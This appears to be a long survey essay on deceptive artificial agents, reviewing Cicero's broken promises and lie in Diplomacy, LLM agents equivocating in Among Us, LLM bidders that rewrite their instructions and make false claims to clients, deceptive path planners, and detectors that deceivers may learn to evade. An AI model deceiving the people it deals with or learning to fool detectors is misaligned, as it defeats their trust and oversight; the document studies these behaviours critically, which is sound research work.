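### Cicero: plans turned into messages

Agents in these games deceive mostly through their actions. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, make promises that aren't binding, and then move at the same time. Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games anonymously in 2022. It scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

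*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero, an agent that combined a planner with a language model. The planner predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations, then chose Cicero's own. The language model wrote each message from an "intent", a set of moves for Cicero and for the player it was writing to. To train the language model to do this, the researchers labelled messages from 40,408 human games with the moves they implied. The labels came from a model trained only on conversations in which the players seemed to be telling the truth.

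For the current turn, the intent contained the moves Cicero planned to make. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this maximizes honesty but could reveal an attack to its victim. Filters therefore removed messages that would hurt Cicero's position. They also removed nonsense and messages that contradicted the intent. In Bell and Whaley's terms, the design discouraged showing the false but allowed hiding the true. Before filtering, experts judged 117 of 126 test messages consistent with the plan.

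Meta said it wanted Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke to. Park and colleagues found broken promises, a planned betrayal and a plain lie in the game transcripts. These cases probably have different causes.

The lie is the easiest to explain. Cicero's servers had gone down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The intents covered only moves on the board, so the planner had no control over such a claim. The language model had learned from human players, who could say such things truthfully.

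An agent can also break a promise without having planned to deceive. Playing as Austria, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. It recalculated its intents whenever it sent or received a message, and nothing in its design held it to earlier intents. So it could make a promise that matched its current intents and break it after they changed.

Cicero's betrayal of England is harder to explain without a deceptive planner. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that this can't be a change of mind, because the agreement with Germany came first. The order of events supports them, but Cicero's design allows another explanation. Its planner chose intents only for the current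 turn, while a model that imitated human players supplied those for later turns. If the promise concerned a later turn, it may not have reflected anything Cicero planned. The intent stored with each message would show whether Cicero already planned the attack when it wrote to England.

Cicero's planner predicted what every player would do, so *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* goes too far in citing Cicero as an agent that hides information without an explicit model of its opponent. Cicero did lack a step that searched for a false belief worth creating.

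The transcripts also don't show what England would have done without the promise. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) addresses this by recording the moves human players intended before any conversation began, so that a later change could count as persuasion. Over 24 games with 69 human players, Cicero usually finished with more territory than they did. The players could often tell which opponent was Cicero, especially if they had played against it before.

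### Vague talk in Among Us

More recent agents often have no separate planner, so one language model chooses both what to do and what to say. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us with agents based on Meta's Llama 3.2. Each game has four to eight players. Most are crewmates with tasks to finish, and the others are impostors, who kill crewmates and try to avoid suspicion. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss what they have seen and vote on whom to eject.

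A second language model, Gemini, labelled 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, or vague and noncommittal language. It labelled 2.2% as false statements and 0.7% as omissions of relevant facts, and the rest as unclassifiable. None of these forms predicted who won. Equivocation increased with the number of ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. A simpler explanation is that games with more ejections have more meetings, and so more statements of every kind.

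The paper's example of equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." An impostor might say this to avoid a question, but a crewmate might say it because it is true. Gemini also applied the label to crewmates, who have no role to hide. The 91.2% is therefore weak evidence of how often these agents tried to mislead anyone, though it is good evidence of how they talk.

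### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave six stronger models a clearer reason to lie. Two agents bid for a client's job, and each has a private profile with its true costs, skills and delivery time. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs $6,500, so neither can meet the client's terms. GPT-4o plays the client, who sees only what the bidders say. It also plays an auditor, who compares their statements with the profiles and counts the false claims.

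The "evolution" in the title doesn't retrain the model. After a session the bidder reviews what happened, writes down why it won or lost, and uses this to rewrite its own instructions once. The table shows the results before and after the rewrite for bidders whose original instructions said nothing about deception:

| Model | Sessions won | Sessions with a false claim | False claims per session |
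|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 3.46 → 3.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 3.06 → 3.54 |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 3.26 → 3.64 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 3.62 → 3.74 |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 3.54 → 3.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 3.02 → 3.42 |

All six models were already making false claims in at least 84% of sessions before this process began, although Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges through it. How often the models won changed far more than how often they lied. GPT-5 won eight times as often but made only 13% more false claims, so it must have made its claims more persuasive or improved its bids in some other way.

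Part of the increase may also come from the test procedure. The figures for "before" are from sessions in which each bidder made one offer, and in those the two bidders together won at most 12% of the time. The client must have turned both down in most sessions, although its printed instructions tell it to name a winner. In longer debates between bidders, the two win rates always add up to 100%. (The paper also reports the share of turns that contain a falsehood. For single offers this should equal the share of sessions that contain one, but the printed numbers differ.)

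In another version, Ying and colleagues advised the agents to win without lying. Gemini then won every session. But the auditor counted 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session for Gemini and Kimi, compared with about 3.7 when they got no such advice. Ying and colleagues interpret this as more intense rhetoric, but they define the measure as a count of falsehoods. These results can't show that honest bidders lose to deceptive ones, because the supposedly honest bidders were lying too.

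The claim that deception transfers better to new situations has the same problem, and it is based on nine unseen scenarios. Qwen won all nine with a strategy developed under advice to deceive, and six with one developed under advice to be honest.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

A false bid can be an error, for example if a model confuses the client's deadline with its own delivery time and promises 14 days. The survey *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* leaves intention out of its definition of deception and separates deception from hallucination by whether the speaker gains from the listener's response. That test doesn't distinguish deception from error here, because the confused bidder may also win the contract.

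Ying and colleagues looked for intention in the agents' written reviews of their sessions. Without any advice about honesty, Gemini chose to deceive in 80% of cases and Qwen in 60%. When asked to judge their own statements, the agents recognized every one that the auditor had marked as deceptive. This is better evidence of intention than a label on the wording alone, and the reviews matter because the agents used them to rewrite their instructions. However, this part of the study covered only three models and ten scenarios, and the agents had explicit permission to deceive, so it doesn't establish that the false claims in the table were deliberate.

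After being advised to deceive, Gemini recognized only 67% of its deceptive statements and Qwen 70%. Ying and colleagues describe this as self-deception, but one of their examples is an agent that admits giving misleading information and calls it "bluffing" rather than deception. That agent may still know that the information was false.

Milkowski and Weninger had similar evidence, because their program saved each agent's private reasoning, but they classified only what the agents said aloud. Comparing the reasoning with the statements could have shown which vague answers came from agents that had decided to avoid a question.

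A more direct test would remove the incentive to deceive. If a bidder stops promising delivery in 14 days when the client already believes it can deliver on time, the promise was probably meant to create that belief. If the bidder still makes the promise, it is more likely to be confused. The same test shows whether the robot dropped its lantern to fool the guard.

The Among Us result covers only one model family. Milkowski and Weninger cite 2025 experiments by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, who tested different models on the game and found that reasoning models were often better at deceiving than at detecting deception. The six models in the bidding study are also from 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Llama 3.2's answers were often vague, but that doesn't mean other language models are limited to vagueness, especially since the stronger bidders made specific false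 claims in most of their sessions.

### Does removing the module remove the capacity?

Christian's planner can only lie about facts that someone has listed for it. Training can produce tactics that nobody listed, such as AlphaStar's feints, and D-BOS can even learn whom to mislead. But training also makes it harder to see why the agent acts as it does and to make it stop.

| System | Source of the deception | What an analyst can inspect | What remains after removing that source |
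|---|---|---|---|
| Christian's planner | A search for useful lies | The lies and the plan they support | An ordinary planner |
| Shinde and colleagues' honeypot defender | Ordinary comparison of actions by expected reward | Probabilities for the attacker's beliefs | There is no separate part to remove |
| Liu and colleagues | A rule applied to learned values | The rule and each goal's probability | An honest agent |
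| Aitchison and colleagues | A bonus during training | The bonus and the estimated beliefs | The trained policy, unchanged |
| Sane and colleagues | A critic during training | The value of each set of beliefs | The trained policy, unchanged |
| Ying and colleagues | The language model and its rewritten instructions | The instructions and written reviews | A model that already made false claims |

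In hidden-role training, the agent keeps deceiving after the designers remove the deception module, because the misleading behaviour is by then part of the policy. Changing it would take more training, perhaps with the sign of the bonus reversed so that the agent is rewarded for revealing its role.

The critic in D-BOS shows which beliefs training favoured, and Sane and colleagues argue that people can inspect it to see what the agent is trying to make others believe. But the finished policy receives only the agent's role and observations, so it doesn't record which belief a particular action was meant to create. An explicit planner can record this for every decoy it places.

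*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* claims that deception can't be removed from advanced AI without damaging its core intelligence. This is too strong as a general rule, since Liu and colleagues' agent still finds its way without the deceptive rule. A weaker, more plausible claim is that an agent that can predict how others respond to what they see can use the same ability to mislead them. The robot in the walled yard needs no deception module to find the lantern plan. If its planner models guards as walking towards lights, an ordinary search for the most efficient successful plan will find it.

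Removing the opponent model would prevent this, but it would also prevent honest uses, such as predicting that a guard will step aside for a delivery. A designer could instead keep the model and have the planner reject any plan that it expects to make the opponent believe something the planner considers false. The raider in the two-corridor example could then still watch where the defender went, but could not use the decoy. A designer could not add this rule to a learned policy that has no explicit beliefs.

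The constraint would cover only the beliefs in the opponent model. An agent without an opponent model can still mislead an observer. For example, the shortest paths on Masters and Sardina's maps often misled observers.

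## What happens when the opponent expects to be deceived?

Most of the planners described so far assume a target that takes evidence at face value, only watches, and meets the deceiver once. A defender that has already lost a building to a decoy probably won't fit these assumptions. It may discount what it detects, act before the deceiver has finished, or remember the last raid.

### A defender that discounts the signal

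In the two-corridor example, a raider enters through the south and can leave a decoy in the north. Suppose the defender now relies on an imperfect heat alarm in the north corridor. The alarm goes off with probability 0.8 if the raider is in the north and 0.2 if the raider is in the south. If the defender starts with even odds, an alarm raises its belief in a northern raid to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8,

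and silence lowers it to 0.2. A decoy that sets off the alarm as often as a real northern raider therefore sends the defender north with probability 0.8. The decoy plan is worth 0.66, the same as in the original example.

If the defender thinks southern raiders always leave decoys, it expects an alarm with probability 0.8 wherever the raider is. An alarm therefore leaves its belief at 0.5, and the defender picks a corridor at random. The decoy gains the raider nothing but still subtracts 0.1, so the plan is worth only 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45.

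Milder suspicion may not help the defender. If the defender thinks a fraction q of southern raiders use decoys, its belief after an alarm that the raid is in the north is 0.8 / (1 + 0.6q). With q = 0.5 this is about 62%, so a defender that cares equally about both corridors still goes north. But if a southern raid would do more damage and the defender goes north only when at least 70% sure, any q above about 0.24 keeps it in the south. The raider's opponent model therefore has to include how suspicious the defender is and how sure it must be before acting.

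Suspicion can also develop without a designer adding it. Schulz et al. (2023), in *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind*, studied a buyer whose choices reveal its preferences to a seller. Both agents maximized only their own reward, but each could reason about what the other believed. The buyer distorted its choices to reveal less, and the seller learned to reinterpret or ignore them. Schulz et al. measured this with mutual information, the amount one variable reveals about another. In the corridor example, the alarm gives the defender about 0.28 bits of information about the raider's position if southern raiders never use decoys, and none if they always do.

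### An observer that can block the way

In Suttle and colleagues' model, the observer can make one intervention, such as placing an obstacle, and picks the one it expects to raise the agent's travel cost the most.

Suppose an agent is going to goal A, but the observer thinks it may be going to goal B. Each trip has a cost of 10. The observer can block the road to A, which raises the cost of reaching A to 16, or the road to B, which raises the cost of reaching B to 14. If the observer gives A a probability of b, it expects the agent's cost to be

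16b + 10(1 − b) = 10 + 6b if it blocks the road to A

10b + 14(1 − b) = 14 − 4b if it blocks the road to B.

The observer blocks the road to A if b is above 0.4. An agent that kept the observer undecided, with b = 0.5, would score very well on most measures of ambiguity, but the observer would still block its road.

Suttle and colleagues propose two quantities that the planner could minimize. The first is the agent's actual cost after the observer chooses an intervention based on its belief. This cost is 10 if the belief is below the threshold and 16 if it is above. A planner that minimizes it is searching for what Benke and colleagues call a required belief. The second quantity is the highest cost the observer thinks it can impose. In this example, that cost is lowest at b = 0.4, where the observer is indifferent between the two roads, so a small error in the opponent model could put the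 observer's belief on the wrong side of the threshold.

Suttle and colleagues tested their planners on two small grid maps, with the observer placing a single obstacle at different times. Each map had a "critical deception window", from steps 1 to 5 on one and 19 to 30 on the other, when the observer's belief depended strongly on the agent's position and an obstacle could greatly lengthen the path. For most of the steps in these windows, the new planners found shorter paths than the earlier planners of Savas and colleagues, which assume a passive observer. The new planners also matched or beat a cautious planner that prepares for the worst possible obstacle. But one of the earlier planners did better in the last few steps of the second window, and the earlier planners also did better outside the window on the first map.

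The observer in these tests can act, but it is still naive. It assumes the agent is taking a roughly efficient route to some goal and never considers that the agent may be trying to influence where the obstacle goes.

### An observer that acts at every step

*The Eater and the Mover Game* (Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues, 2023) studies an observer that is much harder to fool. The Mover walks across a grid to one of two piles of bananas. The Eater doesn't know which pile the Mover wants, and after each step it eats one banana from either pile or half a banana from each. The game ends when the Mover reaches its pile, and the Mover wants the Eater to have eaten as little as possible from that pile.

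The Eater does not estimate how likely each pile is. It maximizes the number of bananas it is certain to have eaten from the right pile, whichever pile that turns out to be. Rostobaya and colleagues found a pair of strategies that form an equilibrium:

- The Mover takes a shortest path and makes all its ambiguous moves first. An ambiguous move changes its distance to both piles by the same amount.
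- After an ambiguous move, the Eater adds what it has eaten from each pile to the Mover's distance from that pile. It eats from the pile with the lower total, or half from each if the totals are equal.
- After a move that brings the Mover closer to one pile and further from the other, the Eater eats from the pile the Mover is approaching.

Suppose both piles are 6 steps away, and 4 of those steps can bring the Mover closer to both. The Eater eats half a banana from the real pile after each of the first 4 steps and a whole one after each of the last 2, 4 bananas in total. If the Eater had known which pile was real, it would have eaten 6. If the Mover revealed its goal first and made its ambiguous moves afterwards, the Mover would lose 5.

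Feinting towards the false pile doesn't help. If the Mover starts with one step that way, the Eater takes a banana from the false pile, as the Mover wanted, but takes an additional one from the real pile when the Mover later has to walk back. The feint also makes the Eater favour the false pile slightly during the ambiguous moves, but Rostobaya and colleagues prove that this can at best make up for the additional banana. In this example it doesn't, and the Mover loses 4.5 bananas instead of 4. In their own illustration, the Mover lost 4 bananas with ambiguous moves first, 5 with revealing moves first, and 6 with a feint.

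This result depends on the Eater guarding against the worst case. From one starting position, an Eater that always split its meals after ambiguous moves would get 7 bananas instead of 6 if one pile was real, but 1.5 instead of 3 if the other was. An Eater that aimed for the best average might accept that risk, and the proof does not rule out successful feints against it.

The Mover gains from ambiguity even though the Eater never holds a false belief, so by the stricter definition that Price and colleagues use, the Mover isn't deceiving anyone. In this game, the Mover can still benefit from hiding what is true, but showing something false only wastes steps.

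### An observer that remembers

A defender can also learn from earlier raids. Suppose it remembers ten alarms, eight of them from northern raids, so it is 80% sure of a northern raid when it hears another. The raider then uses its decoy every time, and the defender always finds out afterwards where the raid was. Each false alarm adds a southern raid to its record. After six false alarms, 8 of the 16 recorded raids are northern, and after seven, 8 of 17 are, so the defender responds to the next alarm by going south, where the raider is. A defender that began with 80 northern raids out of 100 alarms would need 61 false alarms before it switched. A raider that doesn't know how much experience its opponent has can't tell when a decoy will start to work against it.

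In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, the observer is a neural network trained first on honest shortest paths and then over 400 encounters with a deceptive agent. In each encounter, the observer receives roughly the first half of the agent's path and predicts which of five goals the agent is heading for. The observer then updates on the true goal, and the agent receives the observer's prediction.

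The ambiguity rule of Liu and colleagues worked fairly well at first, because the observer had seen little deception, but it steadily became less effective. The paper plots this decline without giving a rate, but by the last encounter the observer was identifying the real goal early in the path. An agent that adjusted its policy after every encounter also became less effective, because each adjustment responded to the observer from the previous encounter, and the observer had changed by the next one.

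The paper's own method, Deceptive Meta Planning, makes a second adjustment every two encounters by changing the policy from which the agent starts adapting. This is meant to prepare the agent for what the observer will learn next. The agent kept the probability that the observer assigned to the real goal lower than any other method did, but its paths were slightly longer.

The explanation for its success is less certain than the result. The mathematical argument relies on a term that predicts how the agent's path will affect the observer's learning, but the program leaves out second-order terms to save computing time, and these probably include that one. The agent's paths were also much more varied than those of the agent that adjusted only once per encounter, and variety alone might make the agent's behavior harder to learn from. The paper is also unclear about whether the real goal changed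 between encounters. If it stayed the same, the observer could have learned to name it without interpreting the path.

In a second test, pirates chased the agent by heading for whichever goal the observer thought most likely. The chance of capture increased with experience for every method, but most slowly for Deceptive Meta Planning, which delayed the loss of deception without preventing it.

### Training both sides together

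Mareddy and Maity (2025), in *Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings*, turn the Eater and Mover game into a contest between a robber and a police officer. The robber has chosen one exit from a city. At each step the officer sees the robber move and sends one unit to an exit. The robber wants as few units as possible at its chosen exit. Mareddy and Maity add more exits and obstacles, creating a version whose equilibrium nobody has worked out, and train both agents at the same time by reinforcement learning.

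The rewards give both agents some of the game's logic. The officer gets an extra reward for covering an exit when it is the only one the robber is approaching. If the robber is approaching several, the officer gets the reward for covering those where distance plus units already sent is lowest. This is close to the Eater's equilibrium strategy. The robber is penalized for taking a long time and for letting units build up at its exit.

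The table shows the percentage of units that the officer sent to false exits when it faced the trained robber:

| Setting | Random officer | Trained officer |
|---|---|---|
| Two exits | 38.9 | 28.6 |
| Two exits with obstacles | 63.6 | 28.6 |
| Four exits | 64.3 | 44.4 |
| Four exits with obstacles | 80.3 | 78.2 |
| Exits in new places each time | 60.1 | 40.3 |
| Exits in new places, with obstacles | 70.3 | 72.3 |

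Training helped the officer in four of the six settings. In the other two, which combine obstacles with either four exits or changing exits, the trained officer did about as well as one that chose at random. Mareddy and Maity nevertheless describe its performance as robust in every setting.

They also write that the trained officer consistently outperformed the equilibrium strategy in the game with two exits, but their figures show the reverse. Against a robber that took the shortest path, the equilibrium officer wasted 24.5% of its units, while the trained officer wasted 28.6%. The equilibrium officer also wasted less against each of the other four robbers.

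Differences of a few percentage points may mean little here. A random officer with two exits should waste half its units against a robber that takes the shortest path, but the reported figures are 46% without obstacles and 28% with them, so chance can apparently move a result by 20 points or more.

The percentage also doesn't measure what the robber wants. A robber that takes 7 steps and draws 2 units to the false exit has a percentage of 29% and finds 5 units at the real exit. A robber that takes 12 steps and draws away 5 units has a higher percentage, 42%, but finds 7 units at the real exit. When a simple robber visited a false exit first, the trained officer's percentage rose from 28.6% to 34%. That doesn't show that the detour helped the robber, and the theory of the original game suggests that it didn't.

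Mareddy and Maity conclude that the agents reached "equilibrium-like" behaviour. To test this, they could freeze one agent and train a new opponent against it. If the new opponent did clearly better than the old one, the agents were not in equilibrium.

### Finding out what the deceiver can fake

A suspicious defender that ignores every alarm also ignores the genuine ones. It would do better to work out which evidence the raider could have faked. Fritzen, Forney and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios*, propose a planner that does this with a diagram of causes and effects. For each agent, the diagram marks three kinds of action:

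- An act changes a fact about the world.
- An investigation reveals a fact.
- Misinformation leaves the fact alone and changes what other agents will find if they investigate it.

Fritzen and colleagues use the example of the party game Mafia, where a few players secretly belong to the mafia and one of the others may be a detective who can learn people's roles. A player who claims to be the detective may be lying, so an agent that has only noticed that detectives often make this claim may trust the player too much. Treating every such claim as a mafia lie would also be a mistake, because a player outside the mafia may falsely make it to protect the real detective. The researchers want the agent to consider which roles would give a player a reason to make the claim.

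Their planning method, Adversarial Causal Expectimax Search, looks ahead through possible sequences of acts, investigations and misinformation. It assumes each opponent pursues its own goals, which may not be the opposite of the planner's. In the corridor example, the decoy affects the alarm but not the raider's position. If the defender could also check whether someone had opened the south door, and the raider could not disguise an open door, the search would tend to favour checking the door over trusting the alarm.

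Fritzen and colleagues have not yet tested the method. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of turns, so with six options per turn, a search ten turns ahead would have to consider about 60 million of them. Someone also has to specify in advance what each opponent can fake. A defender that wrongly believed the door was safe from tampering could be easier to deceive than one that trusted nothing.

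### Training a detector on conversations

Nobody can list every lie available in a conversation, so another approach is to learn from examples. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 5,000 statements from 250 simulated games of Avalon, the hidden-role game in which D-BOS learned to deceive. In this version, three good players try to identify two evil ones. Language models wrote the dialogue, and 4,000 of the statements are labelled with one of 37 tactics, such as "half-truths" or "reverse accusations".

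The other 1,000 statements come from a good player who acts as the investigator, and each includes a record of the investigator's reasoning. For every other player, the investigator considers one explanation in which the player is good and another in which the player is evil, then sets a level of suspicion. For strong suspects, it also asks what the suspect wants it to believe, a question the naive defender in the corridor never asks about the alarm.

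Saad and colleagues used this material to train Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and tested it on 25 games it had not seen. A game counted as solved if the detector named exactly the two evil players at the end:

| Detector | Games solved out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Best trained version of Qwen3-8B | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B before training, same prompt | 12 |

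Such a small model matching Claude Opus 5.5 is impressive, although a difference of two games in a sample of 25 could easily be luck. Saad and colleagues also trained the best version only once. Both kinds of detector they trained learned the nested beliefs, so the comparison doesn't show how much those beliefs contributed.

In 20 games between people, the trained detectors were better than the untrained model at identifying evil players round by round. Their advantage was less consistent at the end of the game, when they named the exact evil team in 20% to 47% of games on average, depending on the training method, compared with 20% or 40% for the untrained model, depending on the prompt. Saad and colleagues acknowledge that machine-written dialogue may lack the hesitations and changes of subject found in human deception.

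The evil players in these tests also did not know about the detector. Once deceivers can practise against it, the detector is in the same position as the fixed strategies in the path-planning study, and the deceivers may learn which statements it flags as suspicious.

### An arms race in theory of mind

A target that expects deception can consider what the deceiver wants it to believe, but the deceiver can anticipate this, and the target can then account for that anticipation. Sarkadi's *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) models this escalation in an evolving society of agents. Some agents deceive and others investigate deception, and they differ in how many levels of nested belief they can handle. The model produced a cycle of dominance in which investigators had to reason one level above the deceivers to dominate them. Higher levels affected the two groups differently, and population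 size and how agents learned from one another also affected which strategies dominated.

Each level adds computation, which probably limits the escalation in practice. Saad and colleagues cite behavioural models suggesting that people mostly stop at one or two levels.

A target may also be able to protect itself without matching the deceiver's level. When Alon and colleagues' anomaly alarm goes off, the agent stops relying on its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a defensive policy.

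One of their tests uses the ultimatum game, in which a sender proposes how to split some money and a receiver accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A sophisticated sender can mislead a simpler receiver about what kind of sender it is, so that the receiver accepts low offers. A receiver that notices something wrong can start rejecting offers, and this threat gives the sender a reason to be fairer. The threat works because the sender also loses from a rejection, whereas a raider has nothing comparable to lose if the defender merely stops trusting its alarm. Alon and colleagues also warn that an agent whose alarm is too sensitive will see deception where there is none.

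### Does deception keep any value at equilibrium?

The defender that ignored the alarm reduced the value of the decoy plan to 0.45. But a raider facing such a defender would get 0.55 by not using the decoy. Once southern raiders stop using decoys, the alarm is informative again and the defender should go back to trusting it, which makes the decoy effective again.

We can calculate where this ends in a simple version of the game. Suppose chance decides which corridor the raider has to use, and the raider succeeds with probability 0.9 if the defender is in the other corridor and 0.2 if it is in the same one. Only a southern raider can use the decoy. As long as some southern raiders go without decoys, an alarm still makes a northern raid more likely than not, so the defender should follow the alarm. If it does, a southern raider succeeds with probability 0.66 with the decoy and 0.34 without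 it, so every southern raider should use one. The defender then learns nothing from an alarm or from silence, and all its options are equally good.

In this equilibrium the defender must still go north at least 24 percentage points more often after an alarm than after silence, because otherwise the decoys would no longer be worth using.

| | No decoys available | Equilibrium with decoys |
|---|---|---|
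| Defender's belief in a northern raid after an alarm | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average chance that a raid succeeds | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Average value to the raider, including decoys | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The defender's beliefs are all correct, including its belief that an alarm is equally likely to come from a real northern raider or a decoy. The decoys are still worth 0.16 to the raider on average, because they make the alarm useless. As in the game of the Eater and the Mover, a deceiver facing an informed opponent can no longer gain by creating a false belief, but it can still gain by keeping the opponent from learning the truth.

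Both calculations assume that the players know the rules and each other's strategies. Sarkadi's agents kept overtaking one another instead of settling, and the learning observer was still improving against every deceiver after hundreds of encounters. In the corridor game, the defender can improve its position only by changing the game. It could add a sensor that a decoy can't trigger, or make using a decoy reduce the plan's value by more than 0.42. With that penalty, southern raiders would stop using decoys and the alarm would again give the defender useful information.

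## How are these models used in multi-agent simulation?

Military analysts use multi-agent simulation to study decisions that would be too expensive or dangerous to test for real. For example, an air force choosing between two aircraft can compare them in simulated battles before buying either. This work is part of operations research, which applies scientific methods to decision-making. Benke and colleagues proposed their deceptive OODA loop for this work in 2021.

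Simulated opponents that bluff could give pilots practice at doubting what the radar shows, which they don't get from opponents that never bluff. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) reports that the computer-controlled aircraft pilots fight in simulators behave predictably, so instructors have to control much of what those aircraft do by hand.

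Analysts also want to find new tactics. *Multi-Agent Simulation for AI Behaviour Discovery in Operations Research* (Papasimeon and Benke, 2021) points out that agents programmed from experts' knowledge reproduce how people operate existing equipment. Such agents are a poor guide to autonomous aircraft, which air forces are unlikely to fly in the same way.

Whatever a simulation is for, analysts need to be able to explain its agents' behaviour to military experts. New tactics are the hardest to explain, because an expert who has never seen a manoeuvre can easily dismiss it as a fault in the program.

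### Rules written by hand

To build a simulated pilot, programmers usually interview experts, turn what they learn into a conceptual model, and then write the model as a program. Gorton and colleagues note that this takes a lot of work and that knowledge can get lost between the steps. The program may be a decision tree, which checks a series of conditions to choose an action, or a finite-state machine, which switches between modes such as "approach" and "evade" according to rules. Many follow some version of the OODA loop. Experts can check the programs fairly easily because each rule resembles something a pilot might say.

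None of these programs needs a model of what the opponent believes, which is probably why they tend to omit deception. According to Benke and colleagues, the standard models don't explicitly include deception, and earlier studies of deceptive agents mostly gave the agents ready-made tricks copied from animals or supplied by experts.

A finite-state machine for the raider in the two-corridor example might contain the rule "if nobody is watching, place the decoy". The rule works against the defender its programmer had in mind, but the raider would keep placing decoys even against a defender that ignores them, because the program doesn't record that the decoy was meant to send the defender north. The programmer could add modes for other defenders, but the rules soon become hard to manage. A machine with 5 modes has up to 20 switches between them, and one with 20 modes has up to 380.

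Attempts to reason about the enemy's mind predate the deceptive OODA loop. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) describes RAID, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA to build software that anticipates an enemy's perceptions and intentions as well as its actions. The paper's keywords include deception planning and deception discovery.

### Discovering behaviour

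Papasimeon and Benke use the term "behaviour discovery" for methods that search for tactics experts may not have considered. Full-scale military simulators are awkward to use for this because they are complex and often involve secret or proprietary material, so Papasimeon and Benke describe a small simulator called ACE0. Analysts typically need a two-week course to start using a full-scale simulator, while most researchers finished the ACE0 tutorials in a day or two.

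The main test problem is a manoeuvre in which one aircraft, the pursuer, gets behind another and stays there. Three scores rate the manoeuvre using two angles. One angle measures how far the pursuer is from a position directly behind the other aircraft, and the other measures how far the pursuer's nose points away from that aircraft. The first score is 1 whenever both angles are at most 90°. The second falls gradually as the angles grow or the distance becomes less suitable. The third is 1 only if the pursuer could use a weapon, which requires angles of at most 60° and 30°, respectively, and a suitable distance and speed.

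Suppose both angles are 45° and the distance is ideal. The three scores are then 1, 0.75 and 0. An algorithm that maximizes the first score gains nothing from a better position, although the pursuer can't use its weapon from this one. Choosing the score is therefore a large part of the work, and researchers who used evolutionary algorithms in ACE0 found it one of their main difficulties.

Those researchers gave the algorithm more freedom at each stage. They first evolved only the numerical settings of a hand-written finite-state machine. They then replaced its rules for switching between modes with evolved ones, and later evolved behaviour from basic flight commands. Another group combined planning with a model of how the aircraft fly and produced a high-performing pilot. Two other groups used reinforcement learning and networks that generate new action sequences from successful examples.

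None of these projects tested deception. The scores depend only on the aircraft's positions and speeds, so an algorithm could discover a feint only if the other aircraft reacted to feints. Even then, no one could tell from the score whether a false belief had put the pursuer in a better position. Papasimeon and Benke also leave open how to measure whether a discovered tactic is new or robust.

### Many plans from one simulator

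The search for permissive behaviours in the deceptive OODA loop requires a set of different plans. Most planners that produce sets of plans need a list of every action's preconditions and effects, which is hard to write for a detailed simulation of a fighter aircraft. *Diverse, Top-k, and Top-Quality Planning Over Simulators* (Benke, Miller and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs only a simulator that returns the next state for a given state and action.

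The method starts with Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree of possible action sequences by repeatedly picking a promising branch, adding an action to it, simulating the rest of the game, and using the result to update the value of every action on that branch. Programs usually use the tree to choose one action and then throw it away. Benke and colleagues keep the tree and extract whole plans from it. They define the quality of a plan as the product, over all its steps, of

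value of the action taken / value of the best action available.

Suppose the raider's tree gives a value of 0.70 to watching the defender first, 0.66 to placing a decoy, and 0.55 to heading straight for the south corridor. After placing the decoy, the raider can take a short route worth 0.66 or a long one worth 0.60. The decoy plan with the long route then has a quality of

(0.66 / 0.70) × (0.60 / 0.66) ≈ 0.86.

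The best plan always has a quality of 1. No ratio can exceed 1, so adding a step never raises a plan's quality. The program can therefore find complete plans in order from best to worst by always extending the best unfinished plan. The analyst can ask for a certain number of plans, set a minimum quality, or require each plan to differ from the others by a certain amount.

Benke and colleagues tested varied plans on a path-planning problem in which the agent lacked some relevant information. The plans helped most when a moderate or large amount of information was hidden. They were sometimes less efficient, but having several made it more likely that one would succeed.

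A measure of difference can still be misleading, because two plans may contain different actions and amount to the same thing. *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (Abdelwahed, Toniolo and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner meant to fix this by letting the user define which differences matter. The planner expresses these differences in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about order in time, such as "A becomes true before B". After finding a plan, it excludes every other plan with the same features and searches again.

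They used 1,358 problems, including levels of a puzzle game and simulated break-ins to computer networks. In most of them, plans counted as different if they had different costs or achieved the goals in a different order. The comparison was with a simplified version of the same planner that rejected repeated plans but didn't look for new features. The averages below come from dividing the reported totals by the number of problems that both versions solved:

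| Plans requested | Problems solved, full version | Problems solved, simple version | Different behaviours per shared problem, full version | Different behaviours per shared problem, simple version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 193 | 222 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
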